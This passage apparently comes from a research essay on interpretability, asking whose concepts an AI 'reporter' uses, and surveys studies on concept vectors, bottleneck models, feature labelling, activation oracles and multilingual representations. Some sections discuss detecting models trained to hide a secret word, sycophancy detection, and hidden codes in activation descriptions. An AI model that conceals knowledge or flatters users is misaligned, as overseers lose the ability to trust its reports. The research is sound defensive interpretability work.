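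Ana and Ben's disagreement about bowls would matter less here. Ana's examples and Ben's examples would each produce a vector that points towards wider vessels, so the sensitivity would have the same sign for both. But a vector alone doesn't include a cutoff, so it isn't enough to determine whether a particular vessel is a bowl.

### A doctor's vocabulary as the standard

In medicine, analysts can take their concepts from a list doctors have already agreed on. Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. Doctors grade the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (most advanced) by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment.

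For grade 4, the method gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to one that they don't. For grade 1 (mild), it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 (moderate). This fits the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

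Expert concepts suit this setting because the reader was a doctor, the signs have established definitions, and she could use the mismatch to identify a likely error in the network. The study is less informative about whether another doctor would have read the results the same way, because the researchers consulted only one.

### Concepts built into the model

A concept activation vector can fail if the network never learned the concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead force a network to learn concepts that people have chosen in advance. The first part of the model predicts the concepts from a picture, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct the concept's value, and the answer will change accordingly.

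Engineers can train the two parts separately or together. In joint training, they minimise

error in the answer + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

where λ determines how much the concept labels matter. With a small λ, the model can bend its concepts away from people's labels if this improves its answers. On a set of bird photographs, Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01. The jointly trained model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for separate training and 17.5% for an ordinary network without a bottleneck.

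They also built a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, using radiologists' labels for signs such as bone spurs. Two radiologists graded each X-ray overall, and the more senior one's grade settled smaller disagreements. For certain other disagreements, a third radiologist read the X-ray, and if that didn't resolve them, all three met to agree on a grade. But only one radiologist labelled most of the individual signs, so the data can't show whether a second would have agreed on those labels.

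The engineers' decisions also affected the meaning of the labels. Radiologists had not looked for most of the signs in patients who never had clear arthritis, and the data recorded these signs as absent, so "no bone spur" sometimes means that nobody checked. Koh and colleagues then dropped eight signs, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training images, so the model has no cyst concept for a doctor to query.

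The bird labels came from crowdworkers, who had less training and were not bird experts. The photographs belong to CUB, a collection of 11,788 pictures of 200 species, and each picture's labels for 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, came from a single worker. Some workers might call a belly red while others would call the same belly rufous, a reddish brown.

Koh and colleagues dealt with such differences by majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow pictures, every crow picture got the label "black wings". Suppose a species has 60 pictures, and workers describe its belly as red in 27 of them, rufous in 24 and some other colour in nine. No colour reaches half, so the species gets no belly colour, although workers described a reddish belly in most of the pictures.

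### What the bird concepts track

CUB has since become the standard test for concept bottleneck models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues compared the species-wide labels with what workers had recorded for each picture. The two matched in about 82% of cases. Among the labels that workers had marked as definite, about 55% of the total, the match rose to only 84%.

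Differences between people's concepts are only one possible cause of the mismatch. Often the body part isn't visible, so a bird with its legs hidden in grass still gets its species' leg colour. Males and females of one species can look different, and the vote keeps only the more common form. Some workers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was in the picture. Because only one worker labelled each picture, nobody can tell how much of the mismatch comes from workers who saw the same belly and used different words.

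The mismatch changes what a high score means. Koh and colleagues' bird models got only about 3% of the species-wide labels wrong. A model that reported exactly what the worker saw in each picture would get about 18% wrong. A model can make fewer errors than that by recognising the species and listing its usual attributes, including those the picture doesn't show. But a model that reported only what the picture shows could also get somewhat fewer than 18% wrong, by avoiding the workers' mistakes. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the bird models list attributes by species.

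Other tests add to the evidence for recitation. Saralajew and colleagues trained a classifier to name the species from the workers' labels for each picture, and it was right 37.5% of the time, whereas published bottleneck models exceed 70%. When they made a model compute each concept from a small patch of the picture, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often used the bird's head to predict the concepts for its body, wings and tail. In a popular variant of the bottleneck model, hiding a body part barely changed the scores for that part. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) had already reported that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the pictures.

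A model that recites resembles the human simulator. Its score for "curved beak" predicts what labellers tend to write about the species and may have little to do with the beak in the picture. This also makes corrections unreliable. If someone sees a straight beak and lowers the score, the second part of the model treats the change as evidence about the species, because it learned to use the score that way. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test corrections directly, so their results don't show how often this would produce a wrong answer.

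Newer methods need fewer human labels. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on pairs of pictures and text, such as CLIP, make it possible to build bottleneck models without labelling any concepts by hand. Elisha and colleagues have also automated the making of the vectors. Their software proposes phrases such as "yellow beak" for each class, a second program outlines the matching regions, and the method discards phrases found in too few pictures or covering too little of the object. No analyst picks the examples, but the words come from models that learned how people write about and caption pictures. The labels may also be less accurate. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), De Santis, Bich and colleagues found that CLIP often got concepts wrong even for pictures similar to those it had learned from.

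### Separate vectors for separate senses

Majority voting and pooled examples both assume that a word has one meaning. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (Göpfert, Haig and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption for words that describe films. One person might call slapstick funny, while another keeps the word for dry political satire. A film service asked for "something funnier" has to identify which of these the person means.

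The researchers start with a model that predicts how users will rate films. It represents each film as a list of numbers learned from ratings alone. They then fit a concept activation vector to the films users have tagged as "funny", and treat films further along the vector as funnier.

Users who differ only in their cutoffs, as Ana and Ben do with bowls, share a vector, and each has a personal threshold: the value that misclassifies the fewest of that user's own tags. Users who rank films in different orders need different vectors. To find these, the method repeats the following steps:

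1. Divide the users into groups.
2. Fit a vector to each group's tags.
3. Move each user to the group whose vector best fits that user's tags.

The method runs until the groups are stable, which took at most five rounds in these experiments. It then increases the number of groups until adding another barely improves the fit. The researchers did not fit a vector to every user, because most people tag too few films. A new user can join the group that best matches their first few tags. A reporter that used groups like these would need fewer labels from each person than one that learned each person's concept separately.

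Göpfert and colleagues checked whether the method finds real senses by testing it on simulated users and on tags they had merged on purpose. For example, they replaced "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" with a single tag, "funny", and each user contributed only one of the three. The table shows how often a vector ranked a film the user had tagged above one the user had not, so guessing would score 50%.

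| Tag | One vector for everyone | Separate vectors for groups |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tag with three senses | 61.5% | 92.2% |
| Simulated tags with one sense | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| "Funny", merged from three tags | 70.5% | 87.4% |
| "Monsters", merged from zombies, ghosts and vampires | 71.8% | 89.2% |
| Whether the film came out in an odd year | 50.5% | 59.3% |

Separate vectors helped most for terms with several senses. But "odd year", in the last row, has only one sense, and splitting the users still raised its score by almost nine points, so a modest gain from splitting is weak evidence of different concepts. The row also shows that a person can have a clear concept that the model's numbers don't capture. Whether a year is odd presumably doesn't affect what people like, so the model didn't need to represent it.

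In another test, 100 people compared films they had seen on attributes such as "violent". On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none, a single vector per attribute scored 0.20 against their judgments, and a separate vector for each sense of the attribute scored 0.39. Part of this gain may be artificial, because the researchers assigned each person the vector that best fitted that person's answers, then measured the fit on those same answers. The number of senses also depended on the fitting technique. One technique found a single sense for 21 of the 36 attributes, while another did so for only four.

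Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that a single network can supply different people's concepts. The model learned nothing about the word "funny" when it learned to predict ratings, but its internal state contained enough information to support several versions of the concept.

### Names for features that nobody chose

In the methods described so far, people usually start with a word and look for it in the network. With sparse autoencoders, they find patterns in the network first and name them afterward. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Engineers train it to reconstruct the original activations from this list while keeping as few entries as possible above zero. Each entry, or *feature*, should then stand for a single pattern, such as mathematical terms or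 misspelled words.

An autoencoder's features come without names, and a typical autoencoder has between 16,000 and 260,000 of them. Researchers can't read examples for all of these, so they usually ask language models to name them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works for 16,384 features of Gemma, an open model. Three language models each wrote a description of every feature from texts that activated it. One of the three then graded all the descriptions by using them to predict which texts or words would activate each feature.

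Humans took part only at the end, when three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability each spent about two hours checking the descriptions with a visual tool. They sorted the features into five groups, one for good descriptions and four for different kinds of failure. In one kind of failure, two descriptions could each look right but divide a pattern arbitrarily. For example, one feature was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature.

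Two of the experts read the example texts first and formed their own idea of the pattern, while the third read the language models' descriptions first and then looked for confirmation. For one feature, the third expert rejected a description summarized as "missing" after finding few examples that matched it, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This expert reversed two other judgments in the same way, and Kim, Lee and colleagues suspect that reading the descriptions first influenced these judgments.

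Agreement beyond chance between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they judged whether a feature had a clear pattern. All three experts concluded that about half the features had good descriptions and that most failures came from features with no coherent pattern.

The experts agreed less about what the language models had overlooked. In the final counts, one expert had 70 descriptions that missed a pattern in the wording and 731 that missed a topic or tone, while another had 1,187 and 243. But software had extended each expert's few decisions to thousands of other features, and these four figures rest on just 14 hand labels. The contrast is therefore better evidence of how automation can magnify small differences in judgement than of how far the experts' concepts differ.

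The study also needed a standard for judging the experts, so one of its own researchers relabelled 233 features after consulting another language model's suggestions. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this standard reflects that researcher's reading of the categories. No one outside the field took part, so the study can't show whether a description that satisfies an interpretability researcher would mean the same to a nurse or a lawyer.

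In other studies, ordinary people have named the concepts. De Santis and colleagues built a bottleneck model that learns its own visual concepts without labels, then asked 72 people to name sets of pictures that illustrated a concept and to spot a picture that didn't belong. Participants found these concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. A name that most people can supply is useful, but naming tasks can also show how differently people describe the same pictures, as in a study of railway safety.

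### How readers respond

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people pictures of pedestrians near railway tracks. An AI had supposedly judged whether each scene was dangerous. To explain its judgment, it displayed a "concept" of five snippets from other pictures. If the scene showed someone walking on the tracks, the snippets might show other people walking on tracks, people doing various things on tracks, or people walking in various places. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and wrote a name for each concept.

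| What the five snippets had in common with the scene | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The same action and the same position relative to the tracks | 62.8 |
| The same position, with one wrong action throughout | 56.6 |
| The same position, with varied actions | 54.8 |
| The same action, with varied positions | 39.9 |
| Only a surface detail such as clothing | 31.9 |

Participants rated concepts that showed varied actions no higher than concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected them to value the variety, because an AI that groups walking, standing and sitting on the tracks has arguably understood what makes a scene dangerous. Users see "being on the tracks" as an imprecise match, even though the AI's developers might regard it as an impressive generalisation.

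The names varied too. Nearly everyone mentioned where the person was in relation to the tracks, but only some included the action, so the same snippets could be named "person on tracks" or "person walking on tracks". When the snippets shared only an item of clothing or a similar detail, fewer than half of the names mentioned it, and some participants just wrote "person". If one participant named a feature and another read the name, the reader could expect something broader or narrower than the snippets supported.

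What people already know also affects what they want from an explanation. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. They chose users with different levels of knowledge about birds and, separately, about AI. Seven had little or no experience with birds, and seven had watched birds for more than a few years or worked with them.

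The researchers showed users of a bird-identification app four kinds of explanation: a heatmap over the photograph, similar photographs, a list of concepts with their importance, and matching body parts from other birds. Users generally preferred the two kinds that described parts of the bird, because these resembled the way people explain an identification. People who knew a lot about AI or were very keen on birds wanted more detail about the system. But everyone wanted practical help, such as knowing when to trust the app or how to take a better picture, and some hoped to learn to identify birds on their own.

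With only 20 people spread over nine combinations of knowledge, the study can suggest differences between experts and beginners but can't measure them. It does show that a single app's users can include both beginners and ornithologists. The two groups would presumably understand "rufous" differently, and the crowdworkers who labelled CUB were closer to the beginners.

Most studies of explanations have also drawn their readers from a narrow range of countries. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. Most of these studies tested only Western participants and did not consider cultural differences, yet drew conclusions about people in general. The paper also examined more than 30 literature reviews, most of which didn't mention the problem.

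Peters and Carman argue that this could matter because people in different cultures tend to explain behaviour differently. In psychological studies, Americans have tended to explain what someone does by that person's beliefs or character, while people in India, Korea and China have more often cited social roles and circumstances. Many AI explanations follow the first pattern. For example, an educational program called Wiski displayed a message saying that it "thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest referring to other students instead, by saying that the exercise suited most users at this level.

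They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to such pairs of explanations, and they warn that sorting people into individualist and collectivist cultures can turn into stereotyping. Their review is therefore good evidence of a gap in the research but only indirect evidence that readers differ. The two Wiski messages also make slightly different claims, the first about the program's assessment of this student and the second about how other students did. A designer who swaps one for the other to suit a reader needs to check that the new message also accurately describes how the program chose the exercise.

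### Faithful to the model and clear to the reader

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what in the model produced the output. Ratings and interviews can't establish this. Müller's AI didn't exist, and Kim, Watkins and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew their explanations by hand. This made sense because the researchers wanted to control what people saw, but even participants who found an explanation convincing were judging a picture that no network had produced. Ratings also depend on whether people agree with the AI's verdict. When Müller's AI called a scene dangerous and displayed a precisely matching concept, people who agreed gave it an average of 91 points, while those who disagreed gave it 41.

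To test faithfulness, researchers need a network whose workings they partly know. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. The scores from concept activation vectors closely matched these measurements.

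They also showed fifty crowdworkers saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network, and asked them to judge whether the picture or the caption had been more important. The crowdworkers were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This design is more informative than asking people what they like, because it compares what readers conclude with what the network does. But it tested readers only on the maps, so it doesn't show whether people would interpret the vector scores correctly.

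A study of this kind can still miss a problem if all its readers use words in the same way. Imagine a concept score that is high for 100 photographs of birds, 80 with reddish-brown bellies and 20 with scarlet ones. A crowdworker names the concept "red belly". A beginner who calls both colours red would correctly predict a high score for all 100. A birdwatcher who reserves "red" for scarlet would wrongly predict a low score for 80 of them, so whether the name describes the network accurately depends on what the reader means by "red".

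The birdwatcher might then conclude that the network can't tell scarlet from brown, or that it recognises the birds in some other way. Renaming the concept "red or rufous belly" would prevent this misreading, but the beginner may not know the word "rufous". Researchers could find such misreadings by asking both birdwatchers and beginners to predict which new photographs would get a high score, and then running the network on those photographs. If they asked only beginners, they would find no problem with the original name.

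## Whose categories language models use by default

The beginner and the birdwatcher read a name that a crowdworker had written. Interpretability researchers now also build reporters out of language models, which generate their own wording. These models learn how to use words from their training text, and later from questions and answers that somebody selected. If the SmartVault's owner asks such a reporter whether there is a bowl on the pedestal, it will apply some cutoff for what counts as a bowl, even if no designer chose one.

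### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. They insert the original's activations into the copy, add a question, and train the copy to answer correctly.

The researchers first instruct the original model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, so that they know the right answer. They then ask it something ordinary, such as the colour of the sky. The decoder often sees only the activations from the ordinary question. If it is asked how the assistant will speak, the right answer is "Like a pirate". The dataset has 16,732 examples, and OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the instructions, the dialogues, and the questions and answers. In one example it describes the pirate as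 "Brash and fearless." Someone else might call the same pirate rude and reckless, but the training favours o1-preview's description.

The tests mostly avoid such judgments. In one, the original model pretended to be one of 25 scientists, and the decoder had to identify which one. The decoder beat GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation, by 18.7 percentage points. The result is good evidence that the decoder reads something from the activations. But everyone agrees on who Claude Shannon was, so the test can't show whose sense of "brash" the decoder uses.

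Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained similar decoders on about a million examples from three sources:

| Source of examples | Number | What fixes the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The LatentQA dataset | 64,000 | o1-preview's descriptions |
| Yes-or-no questions from seven older datasets | 336,000 | The labels in those datasets |
| Predicting the words before or after a passage | 600,000 | The text itself |

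One of the seven older datasets is about whether one sentence follows from another, and labellers persistently disagree on this task. An oracle trained on the dataset learns whichever answers its makers kept.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on facts they had planted. In one test, they used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, they trained models on invented facts about fictional people and gave the oracle only the activations from a person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

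The test with fictional people addresses the question in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) of whether a decoder's explanations represent what the other model knows. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles often answer even with low confidence. If an oracle can't read Maria Silva's favourite food from the activations, it may guess a food that its training text associates with names like hers. A reporter's default usage could therefore matter most when it can read the least from the activations.

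Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) thought the LatentQA questions encouraged vague answers and guessing, so in *Building Better Activation Oracles* they replaced them with questions written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes questions about the second part whose answers the activations from the first part should reveal. This change alone raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. It also meant that a different company's model determined what counted as a good answer.

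Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle put cases in roughly the right order but set the cutoff in the wrong place. On a task of detecting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it was right only 50% of the time, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But when they measured how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", it ranked a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one about 83% of the time. Designers could adjust the cutoff for each questioner, as they could for Ana and Ben, if they had enough of that person's judgments.

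Training can also stop a decoder from reporting a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word such as "leaf". They expected each oracle to specialize in its own model's word. For one group of models, however, an oracle trained on an ordinary model recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model hiding a different word and only 35% for one trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside the oracle that failed to report it. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the predictor lacks it.

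### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders do without labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Writing *h* for the activation and ĥ for the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of

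‖h − ĥ‖²

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The descriptions are in readable English mainly because, in a first stage of training, both models learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts that produced the activations. The style of those summaries persists to the end of training.

Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the first model wrote "cup" for every vessel that Ana calls a bowl, and the second model had learned to interpret "cup" that way. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the description would mislead Ana.

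Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so a code based on odd phrasing is unlikely. But this check wouldn't detect a consistent shift in what a word covers, because a translator would turn each misplaced "cup" into *tasse* and the second model could still undo the shift.

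In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for accuracy. A language model judges which claims in a description are true of the text, and the decoder is rewarded for true claims and penalised for false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used it only for a short final phase. The judge's understanding of a word therefore influences how the decoder uses it. If the judge shares Ben's cutoff for "bowl", a decoder that follows Ana's will lose reward on a fifth of the vessels.

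### Features that languages share

A decoder's use of English may matter less if the model under study represents a concept the same way in every language it reads. In 2025, Anthropic traced the features that Claude models use when asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The larger model shared more of its features between languages than the smaller one did.

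Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the shared space leans towards English. They studied four open models with the logit lens. A language model's final step converts its internal state into a next word, and the logit lens applies that step to the states of earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water" before the model produced *eau*.

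One study had each model write 720 sentences and measured how often the English equivalent of a word appeared in the model's internal processing. For Mandarin, the share ranged from 71% in Gemma 2, which had the least multilingual training, to 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. The English equivalent usually appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama it seldom appeared for prepositions and articles. English may therefore influence the Dutch distinction between *op* and *aan* less than it influences the nouns around it.

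Schut and colleagues also tried to push the models towards a topic by adding a vector to their activations. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. That is harder to dismiss than the logit lens results, since it shows an effect on what the models write. But facts seemed to be largely shared. The researchers suppose that a state combines a fact with a language, for instance

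state for "hoofdstad van Canada" = Ottawa + Dutch

state for "capital of Canada" = Ottawa + English

If so, mixing the two states should leave Ottawa intact and change only the language. The models' accuracy on such mixtures stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, as this account predicts.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and other languages, and found that representations shared across languages emerged even when no language dominated. Removing English from the training data would therefore not give each language its own set of concepts.

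None of these experiments shows whose boundaries the shared concepts have. "Small", "water" and "Ottawa" are easy to translate, and a state can be closest to the word "water" without covering exactly what English speakers call water. Researchers would need to test words whose boundaries differ, such as *frasco* and "jar", on containers that fall under one but not the other. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) has models reason in other languages and measures the distance between their internal states and the English ones as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This more general measure wouldn't settle the question either, because a large distance could come from different grammar as easily as from a different idea of a jar.

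### The same colours in English and Russian

Colour words have different boundaries in different languages. Russian, for example, divides what English speakers call blue into a darker *sinij* and a lighter *goluboj*. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to choose names for the 330 colours of the World Color Survey, giving it each colour as a code of letters and digits. They ran the test in English and Russian and compared the results with answers from 103 British and 51 Russian speakers.

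Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 means that two sets of names divide the colours identically and 0 is the level expected by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers and 0.54 against the Russian speakers. For comparison, two groups of English speakers from separate experiments scored about 0.75 against each other. The table shows the number of colours for which each Russian name was the most common.

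| Russian name | GPT-4 | Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| *Sinij* (blue) | 18 | 29 |
| *Goluboj* (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
| *Fioletovyj* (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| *Lilovyj* (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 made the Russian distinction when prompted in Russian, but it applied *sinij* much more narrowly than the Russian speakers did. Its English colour naming was also unusual in places, with 46 of the colours called turquoise, compared with only 15 for people.

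GPT-4 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. Everyone also had to choose from a list of 15 colour names that GPT-4 had supplied, which may have hidden distinctions that people would have made unprompted. Instructions, too, can make the categories coarser or finer. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses one prompt that requires a single basic word and forbids "light" or "blue-green", and another that allows any everyday description. A reporter that answers only "yes" or "no" is restricted at least as tightly as a model given the first prompt.

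Marjieh and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average speaker of each language and note that individual differences remain to be studied. Neighbours who speak the same language can name colours differently, so a model could match the average Russian speaker and still mislead many Russian speakers.

Comparing models with surveys from different countries has the same problem. An opinion survey such as the World Values Survey also wouldn't show whether a model shares people's categories, because a model could share most Americans' opinions about family and yet count different people as relatives. The questionnaire about the rebuilt rowboat would work better, since it asks people to classify something. But most of the disagreement there was within countries, so even a model that matched the majority in every country would choose a different boat than many people did.

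### Concepts that may resist any translation

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that for some concepts there is no faithful translation for a model to find. They collect many sentences that contain a word and use a language model to turn each use into a point in space. The word's meaning is then a cloud of points. A faithful translation has to satisfy two conditions:

- It takes the centre of one cloud close to the centre of the other.
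- It keeps uses that are near neighbours in the first cloud near each other after translation.

Two concepts are "unalignable" if no mapping between the clouds meets both conditions within chosen tolerances. The main example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. Its four registers reflect things such as rank and what one person owes another. A translator who always writes "good job" gets the central meaning roughly right but loses the differences between the registers.

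The definition depends heavily on the requirement that every translated point land on an actual use in the other language. Without it, one could slide the whole first cloud across until the centres met, without changing any distances between neighbours. So the definition captures whether the other language already has a matching range of uses for one expression. A reporter has more freedom, because it can use a whole sentence to explain that a manager thanked the staff as a superior would, even if English has no single phrase for this.

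Hsieh and Lian's evidence concerns whole languages more than particular concepts. In a small test with ten sentences per language, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated between English and 204 languages. It failed about ten times as often when translating out of English as into it. A language's family and the amount of text available in it predicted translation quality, but its script did not. These results fit their theory, but Hsieh and Lian acknowledge that the results would also fit a simple shortage of training text.

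Hsieh and Lian also studied Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, in nine models. In every model, the three languages with the most similar activation patterns belonged to Yami's own family, Austronesian. But across a wider set of languages, the distance from Yami's activation patterns correlated closely (0.88) with how much text each language has online, so the similarity may largely reflect a shared scarcity of text. Hsieh and Lian then tried to improve translation by adjusting only neurons that seemed specific to particular languages. In the most direct comparison, this beat adjusting the same number of random neurons by 0.29 points on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range from −0.82 to 1.24.

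With only nine models, that result can't rule out a modest benefit. But it suggests that designers shouldn't assume they can use a distinction just because they can detect it inside a model. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles support the same caution, since they contained "leaf" but didn't output it.

### One blended concept, several, or something finer

A language model trained on both Ana's and Ben's writing might represent bowls in one of three ways. It might use one blended concept, with a cutoff of 1.4 for everybody. It might use two yes-or-no concepts and choose between them depending on who is asking. Or it might represent the ratio and compute either person's answer from it, as the theorem about mediators allows. The two yes-or-no concepts would work for Ana and Ben but not for a third person whose cutoff is 1.4, because they don't distinguish a vessel at 1.35 from one at 1.45. The ratio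 would work for all three people, given their cutoffs.

The colour experiment is evidence against a single blend of categories, at least between languages, because the same colour codes were divided differently in English and Russian. The sycophancy task suggests that a model's state can contain a finer ranking than its yes-or-no answers reveal. The film recommender is similar evidence, because it supported several senses of "funny" though it had learned only from ratings.

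Some evidence counts against the finer account. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared representations from more than 40 language models with classic data on human categories, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's data from Princeton undergraduates. The models' category boundaries broadly matched the human ones, but the models did worse on fine distinctions. They also compressed their categories more than people do, which could discard the difference between 1.35 and 1.45. The comparison can't show whether the models would fit other groups of people better or worse.

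To pick a sense by context, a model must also work out who is asking, and models pick up clues about this. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, usually identified the language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays, so it represented something about the writers that it couldn't readily report.

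Such inferences can go wrong. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of the model's activations identified the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. The likely cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. If a reporter made this kind of mistake about Ben, it would answer him in Ana's sense of the word, and no change of language would alert him.

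On balance, the evidence favours finer distinctions, with context determining where the boundary falls. This evidence is thin and mostly concerns colours and films. When two people share a language and give no sign of how they differ, a model has no basis for choosing a boundary, so it will probably default to a blend or to the majority's usage.

In the colour experiment, GPT-4 saw the Russian instructions and the list of Russian names before it saw each colour, so it may have distinguished the two blues only because the prompt called for it. A reporter would not have this advantage, because a predictor does its work before anyone asks a question. Researchers could test whether this matters by recording a model's activations while it reads about coloured objects in English, then training a decoder to sort those activations into *sinij* and *goluboj*. If the two blues were indistinguishable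 there, a reporter could not answer a Russian speaker correctly from those activations, whichever concepts its designers had chosen.

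## The possible targets compared

Even when a predictor's activations contain every distinction people need, designers have to choose whose concepts the reporter should use. Their choice can change how the reporter answers a question.

Suppose a predictor has inferred that a patient on a ventilator has permanently lost consciousness and the ability to breathe. Her heart is beating, and her hypothalamus, a small part of the brain, still releases a hormone. A physician, a relative and a court each ask, "Is the patient alive?" The physician, applying the usual neurological tests, would say no. The relative, who rejects brain death, would say yes because her heart is beating. A court that reads the Uniform Determination of Death Act literally would also say yes, because one function of her brain remains. If the hormone stopped, only the court's answer would change.

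### Questions that everyone answers alike

Designers could limit the reporter to questions that all the relevant groups answer the same way once they know the facts. They would describe many cases in full to people from each group, keep the questions on which the answers match, and have the reporter decline the rest. Nobody would then receive an answer that uses a word in someone else's sense.

This reporter would decline to say whether the patient is alive. It would answer "Is her heart beating?" and "Could she breathe without the ventilator?", because the physician, the relative and the court agree about those. Someone who knows what else to ask would miss little because of the refusal, but a relative who doesn't know might think the reporter was unsure about the patient's condition.

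The more people designers consult, the fewer questions they can keep. Suppose people's cutoffs for "bowl" vary evenly between ratios of 1.2 and 1.7. If designers consult *n* people at random, the average gap between the lowest and highest cutoffs is

0.5 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With ratios spread evenly between 1 and 2, this removes about 17% of the vessels when *n* is 2 and 41% when it is 10. One person with a very unusual cutoff could remove most of the remaining vessels, so designers still have to decide whose disagreement counts. They can reply that an owner who needs to know about a disputed vessel can ask for its ratio. Many disputed questions have a similar substitute, but someone has to find it.

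People who agree on the cases they have seen may still disagree on the next one, as the two organisers did when the foreign pilot arrived. Designers can reduce this risk by testing people on strange, invented cases.

### Whether safety needs the disputed questions

Christiano and colleagues would accept leaving many of these questions unanswered. They think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, which assumes that people can stay safe with answers to unambiguous questions alone. By using a single "human" model, they also assume that an unambiguous question has the same answer for everyone.

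Differences between people threaten the assumption of a common answer most directly. The physician and the relative both know the facts and find the question clear, yet they give opposite answers. ARC's informal checklist for deciding whether a reporter has hidden something requires the two possible answers to differ by a lot compared with any ambiguity in the definition. This condition excludes Ana and Ben's dispute about a vessel with a ratio of 1.4, but not the disagreement between the physician and the relative, because "dead" and "alive" are very different answers.

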